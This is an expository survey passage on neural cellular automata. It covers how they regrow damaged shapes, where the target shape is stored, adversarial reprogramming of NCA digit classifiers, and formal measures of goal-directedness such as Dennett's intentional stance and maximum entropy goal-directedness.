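These are anecdotes, but they agree with what Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote about the central area in 2020. One user suggested that the centre matters because the shape grows from a seed there. Another objected that cells can evidently repair a hole from any side, so repair can't simply run outwards from the middle. Nobody in the thread tested either idea.

Textures give a clearer example of regrowth without damage training. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu, 2026) reports that an NCA trained on a single texture learns to repair itself with only the pool in training. This is an easier task than regrowing a lizard's head, because any patch that fits its surroundings counts as a repair. When one NCA learned several textures, the pool was no longer enough, and the damaged area filled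 with pieces of the wrong textures.

### How much a cell has to sense

Spitznagel and Keuper also compared six ways for a cell to sense its surroundings. Each of their models can grow any of five emojis, and every cell carries a label specifying which one. They trained all the models with a pool and with damage. In one test, they erased a circular region of a finished emoji and let the rule run for another 300 steps. In the other, which they call mutation, they changed only the label, so the grid had to turn one emoji into another.

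They measured distance from the target with a standard metric that compares how a pretrained vision network responds to two images. Identical images score 0. The formula for recovery is the same as in the tests by Zuo and colleagues, except that this distance replaces the squared error.

| What each cell senses | Parameters | Recovery after damage | Recovery after a new label | Distance from target 300 steps after damage |
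|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 cells, fixed Sobel filters | 8,000 | 84.9% | 93.6% | 0.144 |
| 3×3 cells, learned filters | 23,000 | 58.7% | 95.8% | 0.128 |
| 3×3 filters that learn where to look | 27,000 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 0.041 |
| 5×5 cells, learned filters | 51,000 | 89.6% | 98.3% | 0.042 |
| 3×3 cells plus a sparse sample of 9×9 cells | 71,000 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0.005 |
| 3×3 cells, attention | 80,000 | 85.8% | 95.1% | 0.026 |

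Spitznagel and Keuper conclude that cells repair damage better when they can perceive more of their surroundings. The best result supports this, and so does the third row, where filters can reach beyond the nearest neighbours. Parameter count alone does not explain the ranking, since the largest model came fourth after damage. But the trend is less consistent than they suggest, because learned 3×3 filters repaired much less of the damage than the fixed Sobel filters of 2020, which read the same nine cells with about a third of the parameters.

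The percentages are also easier to interpret alongside the last column, because recovery measures the return to whatever quality a model had before the damage. The Sobel model's picture was already rather poor, at a distance of 0.124 from the target, and it recovered to 0.144. The model with learned 3×3 filters had a much better picture before the damage, at 0.060, and recovered to 0.128. Its recovery score is lower, but its damaged emoji still ended up closer to the target.

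All six models did better when the label changed than when part of the picture disappeared. In the label test, every cell still has a complete set of channels and receives the new label directly, whereas after damage the missing cells have to get everything from their neighbours. Ordinary image networks of about 25,000 parameters scored 100% in the damage test, because they produce the whole picture in a single pass and have no damaged state to carry forward. NCAs are interesting because they restore the picture through local interactions alone, though this is not the easiest way to do it.

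Spitznagel and Keuper also trained the model with learned 3×3 filters without a pool, and its recovery after damage fell from 58.7% to −196%. They attribute the difference to the pool, but their training procedure damages grids drawn from the pool, so removing the pool seems to remove the damage training as well. Zuo and colleagues tested the two separately, and a model trained with the pool alone kept its shape but did not repair damage.

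### Wounds larger than those in training

Catrina and colleagues gave each cell a few extra channels, which they call a genome, to mark which of four or eight textures it belongs to. During every training round, they replaced a disc in each of the two best grids in the batch with random values, varying its radius from 15 to 25 pixels. The trained rule restored the right texture after damage and drew undamaged textures about as well as a model trained without damage.

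Catrina and colleagues then tested wounds from 5 to 55 pixels in radius and measured the result 400 steps later with the same kind of image distance as Spitznagel and Keuper. The distance was 0.224 for the smallest wounds and 0.222 for those of the trained size. It rose to 0.241 for radii of 25 to 35 pixels, 0.278 for 35 to 45 and 0.330 for 45 to 55. Repair therefore worked somewhat beyond the trained range, then became unreliable. They put the limit of dependable repair at about 35 pixels, though they also show a wound of that size that failed to heal. Beyond 45 pixels, results varied from run to run, and some textures settled permanently into a degraded form.

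One proposed explanation for failed repairs of very large wounds is that the cells there are too far from intact texture to infer what belongs there. A disc with a radius of 50 pixels also has four times the area of the largest disc in training, though only twice the radius. Even successful repairs restored only the general character of the texture, and its fine lines ran differently from the original.

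A trained NCA can recover from many wounds whose sizes and positions differ from those in training, which is far more than any glider in the Game of Life can do. But the wounds it can repair depend heavily on the wounds it trained on, which limits what "regeneration" means here. Nobody has mapped the wounds an NCA can repair as completely as Beer mapped the surroundings that a Life glider survives.

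### Decay after development as a model of aging

The shapes that grow well and then fall apart have suggested a theory of aging, which Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) explored with an NCA in *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*. Most theories attribute aging to accumulated damage in cells, or to genetic programs that help an animal early in life and harm it later. Pio-Lopez and colleagues propose that a body would decline even without either, because its cells have no common goal left once the body is complete.

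The simulated tissue consists of cells that share a neural network and communicate with their neighbours. The researchers found the network by neuroevolution, which changes networks at random and keeps the ones that score best. The score depended only on how well the cells developed into a target anatomy. The researchers then kept the simulation running.

The journal version of *Aging as a Loss of Goal‐Directedness*, in *Advanced Science*, reports that the anatomy decayed after development even without noise or any programmed degeneration, and that whole organs disappeared. Several changes made this happen faster:

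- cells that turned into the wrong type
- cells that were less able to solve problems locally
- failures of communication between cells
- genetic damage

None of these was necessary for the decay, so Pio-Lopez and colleagues treat them as accelerators and the lack of a goal as the root cause. In their view, cells that have built a body reach "the informational dead end of completing one's mission", and the tissue gradually stops acting as a unit.

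A plainer reading of the result is that evolution scored the anatomy only up to a certain step, so the rule's later behaviour was an accident. The same thing happened to the flowers and hearts grown without a pool, eight of which no longer matched their target by step 4,096. Pio-Lopez and colleagues themselves mention an earlier NCA, trained by gradient descent without regeneration, whose anatomies kept growing uncontrollably. If nothing constrains a rule after a certain step, some shapes should wither, some should overgrow and a few should stay intact by luck, and this is what researchers have found.

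The word "loss" is also questionable, because the network's weights are the same before and after development. Once the body is complete, the tissue enters states that evolution never scored. This reading also explains why training on later states, as the pool does, was enough to keep all ten flowers and hearts stable.

The model can still be useful for biology under the plainer reading because, as Pio-Lopez and colleagues note, natural selection may also reward building a body more than maintaining it. The simulation illustrates that a body built under such selection can decline without any damage to its cells. It does not show that real aging works this way, or that the cells had a goal in any sense beyond what evolution rewarded.

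Pio-Lopez and colleagues' most distinctive evidence for their view comes from repair. After an organ disappeared, the remaining tissue still contained spatial information about it, which they call a memory of the lost structure. They could restore organs by giving the cells targeted information about what to regrow, most efficiently when that information covered the differences in both the affected cells and the neighbouring tissue.

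The more of the organ the added information already describes, the less the tissue itself contributes to the repair. One test would be to give the same information to tissue that had never grown the organ. If the organ formed there just as easily, the original tissue's memory would have contributed nothing to the repair.

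## Where the target shape is stored and how repair proceeds

A standard NCA can regrow a lost part even if the states of the remaining cells store no information about it. Training stores the target picture in the weights of a small network, and every cell runs the same network. If the target is a lizard, erasing its tail sets the channels of the tail cells to zero but doesn't change the weights, so the cells at the edge of the wound still run the rule that grew the whole lizard.

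A machine built in the Game of Life has no such protection, because Life's rule contains nothing about the machine. The machine's parts, program and any repair instructions are all patterns of on and off cells, so damage can destroy the instructions along with the part they describe. A builder could add spare copies and a mechanism for comparing them, but these would also be made of on and off cells and could be damaged too.

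This makes it unfair to compare regeneration in an NCA directly with fragility in Life. The NCA's network acts as the physical law of its world. It is not on the grid, so erasing cells cannot damage it. An animal's genome falls between the two, since nearly every cell carries a full copy, but radiation or a virus can alter any of those copies. Lenia is also intermediate. Its rule doesn't specify a picture, but a search may have tuned more than a hundred of the rule's parameters to suit one pattern.

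Cells in the lizard's head and tail use the same weights, so a cell's colour depends on what its own channels and its neighbours' channels contain, and the weights alone are not enough to rebuild the lizard.

### Moving the design out of the rule

Several systems use one trained rule to grow many shapes. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi, 2022) describes one called GoalNCA, which pairs an NCA of 10,167 parameters with a small second network whose output selects the picture. The second network takes a list of ten numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies an emoji, and turns it into 16 numbers. At every step, the program adds these to the hidden channels of every living cell. Training pairs grids from a pool with randomly chosen emojis, so the rule has to turn whatever is on the grid into the selected picture. The trained system could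 turn any emoji in the set into any other.

The trained weights still contain all the designs, however, and the signal only selects one. Choosing among ten emojis takes just over three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture.

In a second experiment, the signal stood for a direction or for staying put, and the target was a salamander that shifts one pixel every eight steps. A person could then steer the salamander for thousands of steps around a grid nine times the area of the training grid. The destination comes from outside the pattern, as it did with the network that steered Lenia gliders.

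Sudhakaran and colleagues also conclude that the system works when only some cells receive the goal, but their experiment shows only that it tolerates missed updates. They trained the salamander with every cell updating at every step, then lowered the chance of an update. At 75%, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25% to 50%, it lost part of its shape and moved only slightly. The program chose which cells would skip an update separately at each step, so every cell soon updated, and the experiment did not test what happens when some cells never receive the goal.

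Another system, StampCA, stores the design in the seed. A separate network compresses a picture into a list of numbers, which become the channels of the seed cell. One shared rule, trained on about 3,000 emojis, then grows the seed into the picture. Seeds with different numbers can grow into different pictures on the same grid. The design is part of the pattern, much like the weights that travel with matter in Flow-Lenia, so damage can destroy it by removing every cell that holds the necessary information. Growth offers some protection because it spreads that information from the seed to other cells.

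In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) spread the starting information over the whole grid. The idea comes from biology. In many animals, the mother lays down chemical gradients in the egg that indicate position to the embryo's cells. In the model, a second network takes a cell's coordinates and returns its starting colour and opacity. It produces a different starting pattern for each of 20 emojis, and one NCA rule turns each pattern into the finished emoji. The rule does not distinguish up from left, so the starting pattern has to supply the directions.

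Giving the second network more capacity improved the finished picture without bringing the starting pattern closer to it. Montero and colleagues infer that a good starting pattern puts the cells on an easier path to the target, and that this path need not begin near it. The starting pattern does often share the emoji's symmetry, and some people see it as a rough draft of the picture.

They then compared this system with a version of GoalNCA, training both with a 75% chance of each cell updating at each step and lowering the chance to 25% in tests. The system with starting patterns lost very little accuracy, while the GoalNCA version quickly failed, even though it had 48 to 64 steps and the other had only 16 to 32. A cell that starts with information about its position depends less on messages that may not arrive. When they trained both systems with every cell updating at every step, both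 coped badly with skipped updates, and the difference between them was not significant.

Starting patterns also let a small model store more pictures. The two systems had about 1,400 and 1,500 parameters, and as the number of pictures increased from 1 to 16, the error rose more slowly in the system with starting patterns.

These advantages concern growth and may not extend to repair. The starting pattern acts only once, and the growing picture then overwrites it, so cells erased from the finished emoji would not get their starting values back. Training also used no pool of earlier grids, so the finished picture may not last.

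### A three-number prompt

In *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*, Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the task an NCA performs from how it performs it. Their model outlines organs in CT scans. Along with the scan, every cell receives a task vector of three numbers meant to specify the organ. A genetic algorithm finds these numbers by selecting for good outlines. The model also receives a positional prompt that marks where to start. For a new organ, the weights stay fixed and the algorithm searches for a new vector using one annotated scan, which takes about 26 minutes.

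The table gives the Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). MedSAM is a general medical model with 93.7 million parameters, while the NCA has 211,000.

| Model | 15 organs from training | 6 new organs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NCA | 0.845 | 0.604 |
| Without the task vector | 0.848 | 0.551 |
| Without the positional prompt | 0.753 | 0.066 |
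| MedSAM | 0.758 | 0.734 |

The vector carries information about the organ, because the model still scored 0.753 on familiar organs without the positional prompt. But with that prompt in place, the vector added nothing on familiar organs and only 0.053 on new ones. All of that gain came from the bladder and the stomach, and two other organs scored slightly better without the vector. The fixed rule is therefore guided mostly by position here, not by the vector.

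### Rules that keep learning

In all these systems the rule stops changing once training ends, but in *Petri Dish NCA*, by Zhang, Risi and Darlow, gradient descent keeps adjusting the rules while the simulation runs. Up to 15 NCAs, each with its own network, share a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and all the networks keep training.

Each cell of the grid has attack, defence and hidden channels. When several NCAs propose changes to the same cell, the program gives each proposal a strength based on how closely its attack values align with its rivals' defence values. A softmax converts the strengths into shares, so two NCAs with strengths of 1 and 0 get about 73% and 27%. These shares set how much each proposal counts and how much of the cell each NCA then holds. Each network's loss is the negative logarithm of its total holdings, so learning always pushes it to expand.

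The nearest thing to a goal is the loss function, which the programmers wrote and which is outside the grid; there is no target picture. Unlike in a standard NCA, events on the grid can change the rule, because each learning step depends on the grid's current contents. The rule could therefore lose an ability it learned earlier.

Zhang and colleagues call their results preliminary. They saw spiral waves, and also pairs of territories that grew and shrank together, and they interpreted the paired changes as a sign of cooperation. Two NCAs that both expand whenever a third retreats would produce the same pattern, so this interpretation needs a test, such as removing one partner. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) adds an outer search that evolves 30 such worlds, each with seven NCAs, for novelty. The reported behaviours include large structures that change shape as they move and clusters that copy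 themselves by colonising distant areas, although the objective does not reward cooperation or structure.

### Stored state or active rule under noise

In the examples so far, the experimenters decided how much information about the target shape to put in the rule and how much in the grid. In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) let simulated evolution decide. They chose NCAs partly because, they say, hand-written automata such as Life and Lenia are not known to regulate themselves through feedback. The Lenia patterns that regrew after researchers erased part of them are arguably a counterexample.

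The task is to produce a Czech flag on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Each cell holds four numbers. The largest of the first three sets its colour (blue, white or red), and the fourth is a hidden channel. A genome contains the starting values of all 64 cells (256 numbers) and the weights of the shared network (164 or 192, depending on its design). Evolution can therefore store the flag in the starting values, produce a rule that builds it, or combine the two. The grid runs for 25 steps, with random noise added to every number at each step.

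Hartl and colleagues controlled the rule's influence through the probability that a cell carries out the change its network proposes. This ranges from 0, which switches the rule off and leaves only the stored flag, to 1, where every proposed change goes through. They evolved populations of 96 genomes for up to 2,000 generations, with 75 runs for each combination of probability and noise.

With little or no noise, evolution solved the task fastest when the rule was off. With noise of standard deviation 0.375 or 0.5, it never solved the task with the rule off. Random changes add up with the square root of the number of steps, so noise of 0.5 causes a typical drift of about 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 over a 25-step run. Cell values are limited to between −3 and 3, so this drift can easily change which of the three numbers is largest. A rule can correct the drift at each step, which a stored flag has no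 way to do.

At intermediate noise, letting the rule act with a probability of 0.25 or 0.5 worked better than a probability of 1, because early in evolution the rule is still random and can scramble a good starting state.

Hartl and colleagues then made the probability a gene and followed ten lineages at each noise level. Near zero noise, most lineages evolved to switch the rule off. At high noise, most evolved a probability close to 1. At intermediate noise levels, many lineages kept the probability fairly low until they could draw the flag, then raised it as they evolved to hold the flag steady.

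Evolution also shifted some of the flag pattern back into the cells' starting values. In one run with noise of 0.25, the starting values alone always gave a poor flag, but it slowly improved over the generations, probably because a better start let the cells complete the flag sooner and get a fitness bonus for keeping it. Genomes with better starting values were also less robust to stronger noise.

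The experiment is small, and its noise disturbs every cell slightly rather than erasing a patch. For a harder picture, a smiley face on a 9 by 9 grid, the rule had an advantage only when each cell's network contained at least four redundant copies of its decision-making part. Still, the experiment identifies ongoing disturbance as a condition under which an active rule is worth having, since storing the answer is more efficient if nothing disturbs the pattern after the start.

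### Repair across the whole body

It is harder to see how an active rule repairs a wound, because a trained network is a list of weights with no labelled parts. Masumori and colleagues looked for an explanation in the hidden channels. They trained eight lizard NCAs with a pool and damage, each from a different random start, and let each lizard run for 1,000 steps before measuring anything. Each lizard had about 500 living cells, and in most analyses cells updated with probability 0.8.

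The visible image stays still, but the underlying channel values keep changing. A typical cell changes by about 0.0001 per step and the ten most active cells by about 0.01. This activity continues even when every cell updates at every step, so randomly skipped updates do not cause it. It is strongest in a few small regions that Masumori and colleagues call fluctuation cores, usually near the edges and limbs. When the team disturbed cells one at a time, the error after recovery correlated more strongly with the size of a cell's channel values (0.64) than with how much those values fluctuated (0.33), so the cores are not the lizard's weakest points.

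To follow the whole lizard, the team averaged the 16 channels of each cell at every step, which gave a list of about 500 numbers, and used a standard method to plot each list as a point in two dimensions. At high update rates, the points for an undamaged lizard stay in a compact region as it keeps passing through similar states. The team then erased a disc with a radius of five cells every 500 steps. After each wound, the point moved far away and then drifted back over hundreds of steps.

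The rule had only 64 to 96 steps to restore the picture during training, so the hidden channels probably keep adjusting after the wound has visibly closed. The two-dimensional map is weak evidence that the lizard returns to the same state, because it distorts distances and the averaging hides differences between channels. Masumori and colleagues call their evidence for an attractor suggestive, and some of Kvalsund and Stovold's lizards did not return to their earlier cycle.

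Masumori and colleagues also propose that learning to maintain a shape already creates an attractor, and that damage training only widens the range of states from which the lizard can recover. This fits only partly with the results of Zuo and colleagues, who trained flowers and hearts with a pool alone. Those shapes damped tiny disturbances but barely healed, so any attractor they had did not extend to wounded states.

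A more direct experiment interfered with the repair. After erasing the disc, the team let cells within a chosen radius of its centre update normally. Outside that radius, they blocked any update whose average size across the channels was 0.01 or less, which includes most updates by resting cells. They tried radii from 5 to 20 cells, with ten trials for each of the eight models, and measured the colour error inside the wound.

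Repair was significantly worse for every free-zone radius up to 13 cells. At 14, where the zone held about 74% of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant. The exact cutoff is uncertain with only eight models, but distant cells do seem to matter, because blocking small updates far from the wound left a larger error inside it.

The role of the fluctuations is less clear. Blocking updates below 0.01 removes resting activity, but it would also remove any repair signal that fades below that size as it travels away from the wound. It also puts the cells in a situation that training never included. Replaying each distant cell's resting updates from before the damage could separate these explanations. Repair should improve if the fluctuations themselves helped, but not if the cells had to respond to the wound.

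The team also estimated information flow with transfer entropy, which measures how much one cell's present state improves a prediction of its neighbour's next state when the prediction already uses the neighbour's own state. In an undamaged lizard, the flow mostly ran outward from the fluctuation cores. In the first 20 steps after damage, a ring formed around the wound. Inside the ring the flow pointed towards the wound, and further out it pointed away.

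Masumori and colleagues interpret this as local correction alongside a broadcast to the rest of the body. They rightly present the measure as descriptive, not as evidence of causal transmission. Neighbouring cells read overlapping sets of cells, so two can change in related ways because a third affects both. The blocking experiment is therefore better evidence that distant cells take part in repair.

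Another analysis measured how well three of a cell's inputs predict its next change: its own state and the left-to-right and top-to-bottom slopes of the channel values. At rest, most of the predictive information came from combinations of the inputs. During repair, the inputs overlapped more in what they predicted, and the team suggests that this redundancy makes repair more tolerant of errors. The overlap may also just reflect the wound, a large disturbance that affects all three inputs at once.

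### Overruling the cells of a trained automaton

If the target shape is stored in the update rule, changing some cells' states should have only a temporary effect. In an NCA that classifies handwritten digits, by contrast, the answer exists only in the cells' states.

*Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020) describes a neural cellular automaton with fewer than 25,000 parameters. Its living cells are the pixels of a handwritten digit. Each cell has ten output channels, one for each possible digit, and nine more for communication, and reads the brightness of its own pixel and its neighbours'. No cell has access to the whole shape, but all of them have to output the right digit. Training sometimes replaces the digit halfway through a run, so the cells have to learn to change their output.

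In the most stable version, 95.3% of cells gave the correct digit after 200 steps. In 88.1% of the test images, every cell gave the same answer. An earlier version with a different loss function was about as accurate, but its cells agreed completely in only 66.2% of images, and some cells kept switching between answers. When the digit changed, the cells usually settled on the new one within a few steps.

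In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues tried to mislead a neural cellular automaton trained to classify digits. They froze the trained rule, replaced a random 10% of the cells with cells running a second rule, and trained the second rule to make the whole group answer "eight". This took as few as 2,000 training steps, about a hundredth of what the original rule had needed. In tests, replacing 1% of the cells was often enough. The replacement cells have to keep sending misleading signals to maintain the effect. After the researchers removed these cells, most digits returned to the right answer.

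The same attack worked far less well on the lizard. With 10% altered cells, the lizard sometimes lost its tail, sometimes kept a shorter one, and sometimes became unstable. An attempt to turn it red failed completely at 10%. At 60%, some of the original cells turned red, but the lizard broke down when the simulation ran for longer than in training.

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit automaton relies more than the lizard automaton on messages from distant cells. If a 1 becomes a 7, the cells in the lower stroke see no change around them and can correct their answer only if information reaches them from the top. A lizard cell never has to become part of anything else. The way the target is stored also supports this suggestion. The digit rule contains a procedure for reading all ten digits, and the current answer is held in channels that an altered cell can influence, whereas the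 lizard rule contains a single answer.

The researchers also tried changing every living cell in the body. At every step they multiplied each cell's 16 channels by the same 16 by 16 matrix, which they had trained to produce a different lizard, such as one without a tail or a blue one. Most of these changes worked, though the headless lizard also lost other details. Applying the tailless change at partial strength left part of the tail, and reversing it made the tail longer until the lizard grew out of control.

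When the multiplication stopped, the lizard returned to its original form and regrew its tail. The experiments produced no altered shape that lasted on its own. This is the clearest demonstration that the target shape is stored in the rule and that the cell states only carry out the growth.

Lasting changes require altering the rule. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a trained NCA and added small adjustments to them. The smallest such adjustment, called rank-one, is the product of one column of numbers and one row. Adjusting the 6,144 weights between the 48 inputs and 128 hidden units of the 2020 network this way would take only 48 + 128 = 176 numbers. One such adjustment made an emoji wider and another made it taller.

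These adjustments could be added together, worked at sizes beyond those in training, and resized other emojis whose rules had started from the same frozen weights. Small, coordinated changes to the weights in a few directions can therefore alter the whole shape while mostly preserving its details, so the rule does not store the picture as a fixed list of pixels.

### Neighbouring bodies and an identity signal

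When the rule contains the whole target, two patterns on the same grid can interfere with each other. Both run the same weights, and ordinary training doesn't teach cells where one body ends and the other begins. Two geckos grown close together often lose their outlines and develop growths that begin to form new geckos.

In *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold (2025) gave each cell one extra channel. The control model could use the channel freely. A second model learned to hold it at 1.0 in every living cell, and a third learned to copy the seed's value, which was 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0 during training. Each model was trained only to grow a single gecko. Stovold then tested the models on pairs of geckos, growing 560 pairs per model (1,680 in total) and varying the distance between the seeds and the delay between planting them.

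After 1,000 steps, the control model's errors varied much more than those of the other two at every distance except the largest, where the geckos hardly touched. A single shared identity value was enough for this improvement. The name "identity" is misleading because the channel cannot distinguish two geckos that both hold 1.0. Perhaps the extra requirement helps the rule distinguish finished body from empty space, but Stovold did not test how the effect arises.

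Some geckos also moved aside when they grew into each other's space, although training had included neither movement nor neighbours. This happened more often in the model that copied its seed's value. In seven of nine further pairs, grown from different combinations of seed values, one gecko moved away. In the other two, a gecko that had started from 0.0 broke up. Stovold grew more pairs and found that geckos started from 0.0 were generally less stable.

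The movement is consistent with how the rule works. Training compares the gecko with a picture at a fixed place on the grid, but cells sense only their neighbours, so the weights specify how the parts of a gecko fit together, not where it should be. If an adjacent pattern disturbs one side, the gecko can regain its shape a few cells away, and nothing in the rule returns it to its starting point.

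## Whether these patterns are goal-directed: definitions and measurements

The geckos that moved aside and regained their shape meet the easier half of the working definition of goal-directedness, because they reach the same outcome despite disturbances. It is less clear whether they do so by adjusting their behavior, since a gecko's cells apply the same rule at every step, whether or not it is damaged. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for such cases, which give conflicting results for marbles, gliders and lizards.

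### Goals as a way of predicting

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, we take the physical stance when we predict a system's behavior from its make-up and the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat the system as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. On Dennett's account, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting its behavior.

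*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves in the go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of its play.

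Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer compares how probable a system's behaviour is under two families of models. A "device" model maps inputs directly to outputs. In an "agent" model, the system has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule, so the family that gave the observed behaviour the higher probability ends up more probable.

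They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models base each move on the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which makes 24 possible situations. The agent models have four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the surprise for each family, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the behaviour. A lower number means a better fit.

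| Behaviour of the triangle | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
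| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The gap of 6.85 in the second row corresponds to odds of about 940 to one. The agent description does better in the fourth row only because Orseau and colleagues let the goal change partway through. With a single fixed goal, its surprise was 92.1.

The triangle that turns at walls is the closest match to a Lenia pattern among obstacles. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its behavior very well, though an observer might think it wants to avoid walls. However, the result also depends on the goals that Orseau and colleagues listed, and avoiding walls was not one of them.

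The observer's computing resources also matter. With unlimited computing time, the device models would include programs that plan towards a goal, so the device description of an agent would be at most a fixed amount longer than its agent description.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea and defines a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

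Suppose a creature finds food on its left or its right, with equal chance, and turns towards the food 90% of the time. The candidate goal is worth +1 for reaching the food and −1 for missing it. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Build a family of model choosers, one for each level of skill. At each level, MEG uses the most random chooser with that success rate, because it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. Here such a chooser turns towards the food with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). At β = 0 it flips a coin, and at large β it almost never misses.
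2. Find the β that best predicts the creature. This is β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives a probability of exactly 0.9.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the creature's choices: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.
4. Subtract the same average for a coin flip, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The result is about 0.37.

For a choice between two options, MEG is therefore ln 2 minus the entropy of the choice probabilities, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A creature that always finds the food scores 0.69, and one that turns at random scores 0. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80% of the time scores only 0.19.

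A creature that turns away from the food 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than consistent pursuit. The maximum score grows with the number of options, from ln 2 for two to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four, and it adds up over successive choices. The score is always zero for a goal the system cannot affect.

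Goals that are easier to reach give lower goal-directedness scores. In a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best possible behaviour at each size. Its score fell as the goal grew, because more behaviours would have reached the goal anyway. The marble in its bowl is the extreme case, since every possible path ends at the bottom.

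### What a cellular automaton does not supply

To compute MEG, a researcher has to specify which variable is the decision, what its alternatives are and which variables the goal may depend on. These choices are obvious for a mouse in a maze, but less so for a cellular automaton, which consists of a rule and a grid of numbers. Caspar Oesterheld combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem for cellular automata in 2016, but MacDermott and colleagues note that he did so without a specific model of behaviour.

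For the Flow-Lenia pattern that climbs towards a chemical source, a researcher could record every 50 steps whether the pattern had moved up or down the gradient. If this is treated as a choice between two options, the maximum score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per choice. If the researcher instead sorted the pattern's heading into 36 sectors of ten degrees, the maximum would rise to ln 36 ≈ 3.58, although the pattern's behaviour would be the same.

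Most of these systems are also deterministic, so "90% of choices" must mean 90% across a range of starting positions. This doesn't change MEG, which is 0.37 in the two-way example whether the mistakes happen by chance or always happen at a tenth of the possible angles of approach.

Finding alternative behaviors is harder. The algorithms for MEG compare a system with others that behave differently in the same environment. The rule and the grid determine a pattern's next move, so a researcher can create alternatives only by changing the rule or pushing the pattern from outside, as a neural network did to steer Lenia gliders. These alternatives were never available to the pattern in the way that turning left or right is available to a mouse.

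To test whether a pattern is goal-directed, one must first distinguish it from the rest of the grid. Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), addresses this problem for systems that have the same law everywhere, including cellular automata. Biehl starts from the common view that an agent is an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals. The usual models give the agent its own fixed set of variables, which cannot work for a glider because it keeps moving into new cells. Biehl therefore defines an entity as a pattern in space and time, consisting of particular values in particular cells at particular time steps.

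Biehl proposes that a pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. Suppose two cells are each on half the time. If they were independent, they would be on together 25% of the time. If they are on together 40% of the time, the ratio of 0.40 to 0.25 is 1.6, so each cell being on makes the other more likely to be on. For a larger pattern, one computes this ratio for every way of dividing it into parts, and the pattern is an entity if the smallest ratio is above 1.

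Because the pattern extends through time, this definition can settle cases where methods that look at one step at a time fail, such as whether a glider that leaves a collision is the same one that entered it. But applying it takes an enormous amount of computation. A Life glider has only 20 on cells over one four-step cycle, yet there are about 52 trillion ways to divide them into groups. Biehl's worked examples have two variables, each with two values.

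Biehl notes that soap bubbles also fit the definition, so meeting it is far from enough to make something an agent. The thesis defines perception and action for entities but not goal pursuit. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) later defined goal pursuit for systems that already have a boundary, inputs and outputs. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. Under this definition, an observer assigns each internal state of the system a set of beliefs about the system's surroundings. The beliefs must change as Bayes' theorem requires whenever an input arrives, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs. Nobody has yet combined the two definitions by finding an entity in a grid of useful size and then testing whether it has beliefs and a goal.

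### A goal for every deterministic pattern

Even with a boundary in place, finding some goal that fits is too easy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine coupling any system that receives inputs and produces outputs to an environment that sometimes gives a success signal, which the system cannot see. A behaviour is optimal for that environment if no other behaviour has a higher chance of ever producing success. They show that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic.

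The proofs, sketched here, are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). A behaviour that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and its success rate is the average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, each component must be optimal too, so the mixture cannot be the only optimal behaviour. Conversely, any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one in an environment where the slightest departure from it makes success permanently impossible.

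A glider in the Game of Life therefore meets the criterion, because its inputs are the states of the 24 cells around it, its output is its own next shape, and Life has no randomness. The blinking row of three cells also meets it. The lizard grown by a neural cellular automaton meets it if all its cells update at every step, but fails if they skip updates at random. The criterion is a poor measure of goal-directedness because it accepts the blinking row and can reject a lizard that repairs itself.

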